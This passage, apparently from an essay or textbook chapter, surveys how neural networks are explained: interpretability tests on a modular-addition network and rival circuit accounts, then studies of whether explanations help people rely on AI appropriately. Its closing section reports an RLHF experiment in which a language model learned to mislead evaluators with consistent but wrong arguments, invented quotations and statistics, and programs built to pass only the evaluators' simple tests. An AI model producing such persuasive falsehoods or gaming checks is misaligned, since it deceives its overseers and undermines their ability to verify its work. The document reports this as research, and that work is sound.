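With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbors 1 and 3 come fairly close at 0.62. With three frequencies, no wrong answer comes close. The extra frequencies matter much more when p is 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of the 113 steps in a full turn, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

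The weights that first encode the input produce the sines and cosines, the attention layer and the hidden units combine them, and the output weights compute the scores.

### Taking the network apart

Sines and cosines in the weights suggest that the network uses them, but they could have been an unused by-product. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing components and measuring the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The loss is near zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer.

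The researchers deleted one frequency at a time from the output scores. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, and deleting any other did not raise it. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise. An account that only described addition would not explain why frequency 35 mattered and frequency 36 did not.

They also tested the ten directions in the hidden layer that the output weights use, one sine and one cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers (about 4.73).

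Lastly, they replaced parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula in a single frequency matched the activations well. Overwriting those units with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

This analysis is about as good as any done on a trained network, but it is no use to a person who wants to add modulo 113, because they can just add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

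### What each test can miss

The checks on the addition network are examples of more general tests, and a bad account can get past any one of them.

*Faithfulness under intervention.* Changing the value of a single step is a more precise intervention than deleting a part. In the p = 7 example, an experimenter could keep the inputs 5 and 4 but replace the activations that encode the 5 with those that encode a 6. If the analysis is correct, the network's answer should change from 2 to 3. Méloux and colleagues describe a score for such swaps, which is 1 when the network and the proposed procedure respond the same way to every swap.

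But experimenters can only swap the quantities they have thought of. A swap can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics warned that such interventions may activate dormant pathways, parts of the network that normally do nothing. The output then changes as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

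*Prediction on unseen inputs.* An account built on a hundred examples will fit those hundred. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "accuracy" only for that kind of fit and calls success on new data "fruitfulness", by analogy with a network's training and test sets. But if the predictions concern only the final answers, a plain description of the task predicts them perfectly. Tests of simulatability have the same limit. A harder test is to predict something that the task leaves open. The task determines only which of the 113 candidates should score highest, not the other scores. Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five cosines, with one adjustable number for each, to all 1.4 million scores that the network gives across all possible inputs. The sum accounted for 95% of the variation.

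*Completeness.* Researchers use the word *circuit* for the portion of a network that they think does the job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the standard test. Let C be the circuit, M the whole network, and F a measure of performance. For every set K of parts of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

The same damage should impair the circuit and the whole network equally. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism and the analyst has found only one. Deleting that copy breaks the circuit, but the full network still works, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Unfortunately, an "account" that consists of the entire network gets a perfect score on this test.

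*Simplicity.* The usual way to rule out that empty success is to require minimality, meaning that every part of the circuit must make a large difference in at least one condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the most extreme violation, a full record of every multiplication the network performs on an input. They reject it as a good explanation because it compresses nothing, although it is causal, precise, consistent and falsifiable, and amounts to a proof that the network produces its output on that input.

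Simplicity is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, since counting things treats a complicated part and a trivial one as equal. A network also doesn't have to be simple. The addition network became simple because its training penalized large weights, and the simple solution needed smaller weights than the memorized one. Without that penalty or something like it, these networks never moved beyond memorization.

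A *compact proof* tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. For the addition network, they could run all 12,769 pairs, which gives the network's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation lets the program skip most of that work and still guarantee a figure nearly as high. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor compact proofs, but they report that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

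An explanation deserves some trust if it leads to a discovery about something else. Nanda and colleagues used their analysis to find out why the network improved so suddenly after thousands of passes. Because they knew the key frequencies, they could track throughout training how well the network did with only those frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the circular mechanism grew gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the results on unseen pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterward, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

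An explanation's usefulness is still weak evidence that it is true. An engineer might find that silencing forty units stops a language model from insulting people. This useful change would work equally well whether the units compose the insults, detect annoying users, or only pass a signal along.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these standards and several others into a list of "explanatory virtues", which they draw from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being *hard to vary*. An account is hard to vary if every small edit makes it worse, in the sense that it sits at a local maximum of

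log(accuracy) − complexity.

The clock-like account of addition does well here because it no longer fits if frequency 35 is replaced with 36. "Some of the units represent the numbers" does badly because it fits almost any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuits in general do worse on other virtues, since researchers usually study each circuit separately and there are few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Nanda and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own work took a great deal of manual effort and produced measures specific to one small task.

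A test can itself be faulty, and the risk is greatest when the claim is only a short label for a single unit. Suppose a unit responds to 100 of 10,000 words, and these are exactly the words related to dogs. If the test measures what share of those 100 words fit the label, "dogs" scores 100%, but so do "animals" and "words", so the test misses labels that are too broad. If it measures what share of the words that fit the label activate the unit, "animals" scores only 10% when there are 1,000 animal words, but "poodles" scores 100%, so the test misses labels that are too narrow. A sensible precaution is to make a good label too broad, then too narrow, and see whether the score falls each time. A high score means little on a test that fails this check.

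### Why a reader's approval does not count

Asking experts whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which is very weak evidence of faithfulness, though it takes much less work than testing faithfulness directly. The experts know the task but not what the network computes, which is why they need the explanation. They can only compare it with how they would solve the problem themselves.

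For the addition network, that comparison favors the wrong explanation. Most people would find "it adds, then subtracts 113 if necessary" far more believable than an explanation based on five sets of angles. A mathematician could confirm with trigonometry that the angle method gives correct answers, but only the deletions show that the network uses it.

The problem gets worse when the network is mistaken. The simplified chess network from the first section classifies a sacrifice as sound whenever two pieces can join the attack, although the correct number is three. A faithful explanation has to include the wrong number, so a grandmaster would rate it below a false explanation that gives the right number and hides the error. If developers chose explanation methods by such ratings, they would be selecting for explanations that hide mistakes.

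Researchers can fool themselves in this way too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which initially plausible accounts of a network's internals turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing in the network. In analysis, a reader's approval can at most suggest which hypothesis to test first.

### When several accounts pass

Even when an account has passed experimental tests, a different account may pass them too. For example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use the procedure above, which they call the Clock, while others use a different one, the Pizza.

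Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. A Clock network then adds the angles, for which it has to multiply coordinates, and the attention layer can do that. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network found another way. It took the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and worked out which "slice" the average fell in. For a single frequency, its score for candidate c is

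|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the center, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second is the Clock's score. With p = 7 and k = 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both leave a remainder of 2, and the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. The problem is worse with p = 12. The numbers 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the center even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

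Someone who looked only for circles in the weights would have found them in both networks and called both Clocks. Zhong and colleagues had to test where the two procedures differ, which includes whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. In the network with fixed attention, it did. They also kept one circle at a time and compared all the network's scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula, though wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%.

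That last figure is a warning to anyone who reports a good fit without testing a competing explanation. But the Clock and the Pizza occur in different networks, and a finer test tells them apart, so the case does not prove that analysis has no unique answer. Researchers have also disagreed about a single model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that studied how networks learn a related family of mathematical operations. The teams' accounts of the same model both looked valid but contradicted each other.

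Méloux and colleagues wanted to count the rival explanations of a network's behavior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This function can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "A or B, and not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively.

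They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of parts and checking whether what was left still computed "exclusive or" perfectly. They found 85 such circuits. On average, the units of each circuit could be read as logical steps in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. Then they worked in reverse, starting from only two candidate procedures and searching for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each procedure.

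The 45,543 is less alarming than it looks, because a circuit that can perform the task alone is not necessarily the one that performs it when the rest of the network is present. The 159 are harder to dismiss, because each passed the kind of intervention test that is supposed to separate real mechanisms from imagined ones.

Larger networks had more readings, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but think anyone who believes it does has to show why.

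One reply, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and give a causal justification for every part it leaves out. This would presumably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough on its own, and ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

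Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that there is a unique true account. They adapt an old argument for believing in electrons, which says that if the theory were badly wrong, its successful predictions would be a miracle. Likewise, they argue, an account that predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under intervention could be far from the truth only by a strange coincidence. They consider the account of modular addition, for example, to be faithful in this sense.

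The more chances an account had to fail, the stranger it would be for it to match the network by coincidence. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a false account has few chances to fail, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of such coincidences. A match is much less likely to be a coincidence when an account with five adjustable numbers has to fit 1.4 million scores. But a large amount of data is not enough, as the wrong formula's 75% in a Pizza network shows. The data must also include cases in which rival accounts predict different things.

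Some rival explanations may also differ less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for networks that earlier work had sorted into different types. Two accounts can differ on the multiplication step while both describing the network as putting numbers on circles and comparing angles. Whether they count as one explanation or two depends on how much detail the question calls for.

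The most permissive reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view but don't fully adopt it. It holds that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, so if two incompatible explanations both do this, either is acceptable. An advantage of this view is that researchers must say what they want an explanation for. In the dispute over dormant pathways, defenders of the criticized method argued that its explanations still allowed prediction and control, regardless of what the critics showed about the mechanism.

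People do not always know in advance what they will want an explanation for. They can choose an account because it is useful today, but whether it stays useful when the question changes depends on whether it matches the network's mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza are interchangeable to someone who only needs the answers. But suppose an engineer later shrinks the network to a single circle to save memory. When Zhong and colleagues did this as an experiment, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair at certain distances wrong, whereas a Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. An engineer with the wrong account would look for the failures in the wrong place.

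### Which parts to name

All of these tests assume that the analyst has divided the network into sensible pieces. For modular addition, those pieces were frequencies. Work on modular *multiplication* shows how much the choice matters. Researchers who searched multiplication networks for frequencies found nearly all of them present, with no obvious pattern, and concluded that the networks must use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the wrong choice of mathematical units. It proposes that the right units show the network turning multiplication into addition and then working much like a network trained on addition.

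The trick, as with a slide rule, is to multiply by adding exponents. If p = 7 and we keep only remainders after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their exponents, which are also 5 and 4, to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. This is correct because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Multiplication becomes rotation when the numbers are arranged around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but an analyst who arranges them in numerical order will not see this pattern.

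For several years most researchers thought that the single hidden unit, or neuron, was the wrong piece to break a language model into, though it is the obvious one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some features have little effect on the model's output, so they work like free parameters in the explanation, and that researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification.

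Researchers returned to neurons in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. On October 15, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in an essay that most neurons have one main function and that researchers had misread the evidence to the contrary.

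The main case was a neuron in an early image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of a unit that mixes unrelated things. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are better evidence for Cammarata's interpretation than the plausibility of the label, because a neuron for animals should have responded to the dobermann.

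Cammarata also gave figures for language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that in a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and another 7% did two related jobs. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so each neuron can have two. Press reports compare this with a 2023 OpenAI project in which Cammarata could interpret only about 2% of neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two numbers are not comparable. They come from different models, and a pole is easier to label than a whole neuron. A closer comparison is the older model, GPT-2 XL, where the share rose from 1.7% to about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons, with the help of modern AI tools. Part of that increase may come from a looser standard for what counts as a single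 meaning.

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the research interesting but thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked mixed to him. The problem is similar to the one with the unit that responds to dogs. A label as broad as "pointed things" will cover most of what activates a neuron without predicting when the neuron will stay inactive.

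Nanda also worries that we may understand part of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that we have the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could play a role in something quite different when another neuron is active too. The addition network is a small example. Describing its first hidden unit as rising and falling with frequency 42 is correct and easy to understand, but nobody could tell from that description that the network was adding. To see that, Nanda and colleagues had to work out how hundreds of such units combine and what the output weights do with the result.

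## Persuasion: explaining a decision so that a user accepts it

Suppose a network flags an invoice as a duplicate, and a clerk has to decide whether to block the payment. The clerk might read that an invoice with the same number, date and amount arrived on March 3, look it up, and block the payment. A diagram of the network's circuits would be little help with this decision.

By the weaker of two standards, such persuasion works if the clerk accepts the flag. The stronger standard is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as being able to tell right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. People *over-rely* on the system when they accept wrong advice and *under-rely* on it when they reject right advice.

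### Two acceptance rates

Measuring appropriate reliance requires two numbers. P(accept | right) is the share of the model's right answers that the user accepts, and P(accept | wrong) is the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Ideally the first is 1 and the second is 0. The difference between them measures how well the user's decisions separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct decision, because with only two options it leaves the right one.

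| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 points | 60 + 8 = 68 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 points | 76 + 1 = 77 |
| User accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| Ideal user | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100 points | 80 + 20 = 100 |

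Explanations raised the user's accuracy from 68 to 77, but the user lost what little ability they had to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this loss. The user would be even more accurate if they accepted every answer without reading.

If a is the model's accuracy, the user's accuracy is

a × P(accept | right) + (1 − a) × (1 − P(accept | wrong)).

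Let a be the fraction of cases the model gets right. If explanations raise users' acceptance of its correct answers by r percentage points and of its wrong answers by w points, the accuracy of users' decisions changes by a × r − (1 − a) × w points. In this example, the change is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 35 = 9 points. The gain depends on the model being right most of the time. On 100 hard cases of which the model gets only 40 right, the same acceptance rates would give 54 correct decisions without explanations and 41 with them.

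Another measure is *false trust*, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. In the example, it rises from 12 of 72 (17%) to 19 of 95 (20%). A user who accepts every answer would also score 20%. False trust depends heavily on how often the model errs, so it is hard to compare between experiments that use different models.

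Asking users how confident they feel, or how much they trust the system, does not measure either acceptance rate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends also measuring objective performance and how often people recover from the model's errors. In its first study, participants see the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, to keep their effects separate.

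### Herman's distinction

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive from persuasive explanations. A *descriptive* strategy looks for the explanation of a given form, such as a decision tree, that matches the model most closely. A *persuasive* strategy accepts a looser match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. For example, a researcher might fit a tree with 40 levels to a network (the descriptive step) and then cut off everything below the tenth level so that people can follow it (the persuasive step). Herman suggests keeping these steps separate so that researchers can check the descriptive one against the model without asking anyone's opinion.

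Herman's distinction does not exactly match the one between analysis and persuasion, which are defined by their purposes. An engineer may want the shorter tree only to understand the network, and a completely faithful explanation may happen to persuade. But Herman's warning about human ratings applies under either definition. People understand and trust a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, users will at some point rate an explanation more highly for resembling their mistake, even as it becomes less faithful to the model.

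Suppose a doctor believes that a cough is the main sign of a disease, but a network relies mostly on blood oxygen. The doctor will probably rate an explanation that lists the cough first above one that lists blood oxygen first. Herman expects this bias to build up across the field, even if nobody intends to flatter users, because journals favor the methods with the best scores and other researchers then copy those methods. Herman argues this without an experiment, but earlier experiments had found that people liked explanations that did not help them.

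### Selling a film

Some of the earliest experiments concern recommender systems, the programs that suggest books or films. A recommendation is right if the user would enjoy the item. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, distinguished between promoting an item and helping the user judge it. In their test, the user rates an item after reading only the explanation, tries the item, and then rates it again. A high first rating means that the explanation promoted the item well. If the two ratings agree, the explanation helped the user judge the item.

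Herlocker and colleagues found that people were most likely to want to see a film after looking at a bar chart of how similar users had rated it. Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) recount in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* that Bilgic and Mooney later showed that this type of chart made people overestimate books. The chart is therefore very good at getting people to try things but bad at helping them know what they will like.

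Tintarev and Masthoff call the first goal persuasion and the second effectiveness, and wanted to know whether personalized explanations serve both. They analyzed ratings from 46 people, each of whom judged ten films they had not seen. One group read only whether the film was in a top-100 list. Another read about its genre and a randomly chosen feature, and a third read about its genre and the feature they had said they cared about most, such as the lead actors. Participants rated each film from 1 to 7 after reading the explanation, and again after reading Amazon reviews as a substitute for watching it.

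The researchers ignored the direction of each change, because otherwise a rating that fell from 7 to 4 would cancel out one that rose from 1 to 4. The average change was 1.38 points for the top-100 group, 1.14 for the random-feature group and 1.40 for the personal group, with no significant difference between them. The personal group predicted their own opinions no better than the others did, even though they rated their explanations highest, at 3.09 against 2.38 and 2.50.

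The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The groups had only 14 to 17 people each, and everyone saw the film's title and cover, which may have influenced them more than a sentence of text. The reviews may also have been too positive, since people in all three groups gave higher ratings after reading them.

*Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) tested whether a slanted explanation could lead people to a worse choice. The researchers asked 129 participants which of 400 films they had seen and liked, and used the answers to predict their taste. Participants then chose among three unseen films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their predicted ranking. The explanation for each film consisted of four short comments taken from reviews. A neutral explanation had two positive and two negative comments, and a slanted one had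 three or four of the same kind.

When all the explanations were neutral, people chose the bottom film 32% of the time. They chose it 38% of the time when its comments leaned positive and 21% when they leaned negative. All the comments came from real reviews, so this difference came only from which comments were selected. The differences from the neutral condition are mostly within the margin of error, but the difference between positive and negative comments is more reliable. People chose the top film 37% of the time when its comments leaned negative, about as often as they chose the bottom film when its comments leaned positive.

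Balog and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that even balanced comments seemed to move some choices toward the bottom film, which people chose only 26% of the time without any explanations. This might be chance, or people may have learned something from the comments that the recommender hadn't taken into account, since "top" and "bottom" are only predictions and nobody in the experiment watched the films.

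### Explanations with nothing in them

A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case. It is used for comparison, like the placebo in a drug trial. If it works as well as a real explanation, the benefit comes from the appearance of an explanation or from something else on the screen.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a placebo control with 796 participants. Participants saw two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and had to choose the one that would be more accurate. Bar charts showed how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered to each model. Both models would be used on listings in New York, but one was worse because it had learned from listings in Los Angeles. For the placebo, the researchers set the bar lengths at random.

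The other charts came from two simple models, ridge and lasso regression, or from SHAP, which divides credit for a complex model's prediction among its features. Some participants saw data with a few extra features, many of them blank or zero ("sparse" data).

| Percentage of correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bars (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
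| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Participants shown random bars scored 60.2% on the sparse data, which is odd because guessing would give about 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the bars and chose whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions told them not to. This shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the placebo results almost exactly. Without the placebo group, a researcher might have attributed the 54% for lasso to the explanation.

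On sparse data, SHAP beat the placebo by about nine points, but people who saw the ridge chart did worse than people who saw random bars. The second result is more surprising, because a ridge model is simple enough for the chart to describe it exactly.

A newer experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), used a subtler placebo, a well-written explanation of the wrong case. The task was to judge how large a model's error was, and every condition included the features, SHAP values and performance figures. Some judgments also came with a text explaining that prediction, and others with a text explaining a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the matching text and 45.8% with the mismatched text, differences that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. Only the matching text clearly raised confidence compared with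 no text, but the difference between the two texts was not significant.

Langer studied requests between people and found that people accept uninformative reasons. These experiments suggest that people can respond similarly to charts and fluent paragraphs about a model.

### People and models deciding together

Many early studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the model in those studies was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than people did with its help. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. As in the example of the 80 right answers, anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their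 accuracy.

For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). Every group that had a model's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported the model's answer, and sometimes also those that supported the opposite answer. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

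People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the model's recommendation and confidence, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model alone. When people and a model do better together than either does alone, this is called *complementary performance*. With highlights supporting the model's answer added, people judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, highlighting or arguing for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

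On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations caught more of the model's errors than people who saw only its confidence. People easily recognized most of the model's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these mistakes taught participants to be careful. If so, explanations mislead people mainly when they can't easily judge the answer themselves, which is also when they most want help.

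People's opinions of the model's help did not reflect how accurately they answered. On the LSAT questions, 63% found the help useful when it came with expert-written explanations that included the second-best answer when the model's confidence was low. Among people who saw only the model's confidence, 45% found the help useful, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen to show the explanations.

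More recent experiments have mostly found the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Explanations written by a language model made people follow the predictions more often, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy barely changed.

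*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The study asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts supplied the right answers. Advice from the language model GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy improved by about three points, which was barely significant in a one-sided test. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened slightly, from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but the data do not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

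Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1. People became more willing to accept the overall advice when the two partial assessments agreed, but disagreement did not change their behavior. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed, so agreement persuaded participants without being evidence that the advice was right. Their response was understandable, because two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that don't, and nobody could have discovered from 16 cars that these were an exception.

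### Fluent answers from language models

For the LSAT questions, a member of Bansal's team wrote a short argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone as a preparation book's explanations. This helps explain why the arguments did so little good, since an argument is evidence for an answer only if it would be harder to make for a wrong one.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that it produces a convincing argument for 90% of its right answers. If it also does so for 90% of its wrong answers, an answer with a convincing argument still has an 80% chance of being right. If it does so for only 30% of its wrong answers, the chance rises to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. Only about 36% of the answers with weak arguments are then right, so a weak argument is a useful warning. The value of persuasion to the user therefore depends on how well the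 system can argue for its mistakes, which is a concern with language models because they argue fluently for almost anything.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much readers learn from such text. In its experiments, 301 people read questions and a model's answers with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers measured discrimination as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

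Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored around 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the models had information about their likely errors that did not reach the reader. People also generally overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models.

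In a second experiment, the same questions appeared with long explanations, short ones or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," so the choice of questions cannot account for the effect of length. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

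Wording helped people judge the model's answers when it reflected the model's own uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which a participant had read "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low, or "I am sure" when it was high. In these cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But people who had to answer the questions themselves did not choose better. Even when they knew the model's choice was doubtful, they mostly lacked the knowledge to find the right option among four.

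Links to sources may help readers judge when to rely on an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone in that study increased reliance on both, while contradictions within an explanation were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A contradiction is a sign of error that readers can notice without knowing the subject. If a model learned to be more consistent without becoming more accurate, its errors would be harder to catch.

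### Training for approval

This happened in an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly. The procedure rewards what people approve of, which only partly overlaps with what is correct.

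In one task, a small language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train on, so they imitated those judgments. They had found that people usually test a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

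Training raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on which judgments the researchers used for the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely increased. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, P(accept | wrong), rose sharply:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
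| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers read the outputs and found that, before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its wrong programs more often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the evaluator's own. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

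The evaluators tried just as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly more time on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people far less often. So the damage came from what the training rewarded, and reinforcement learning does not have to cause it.

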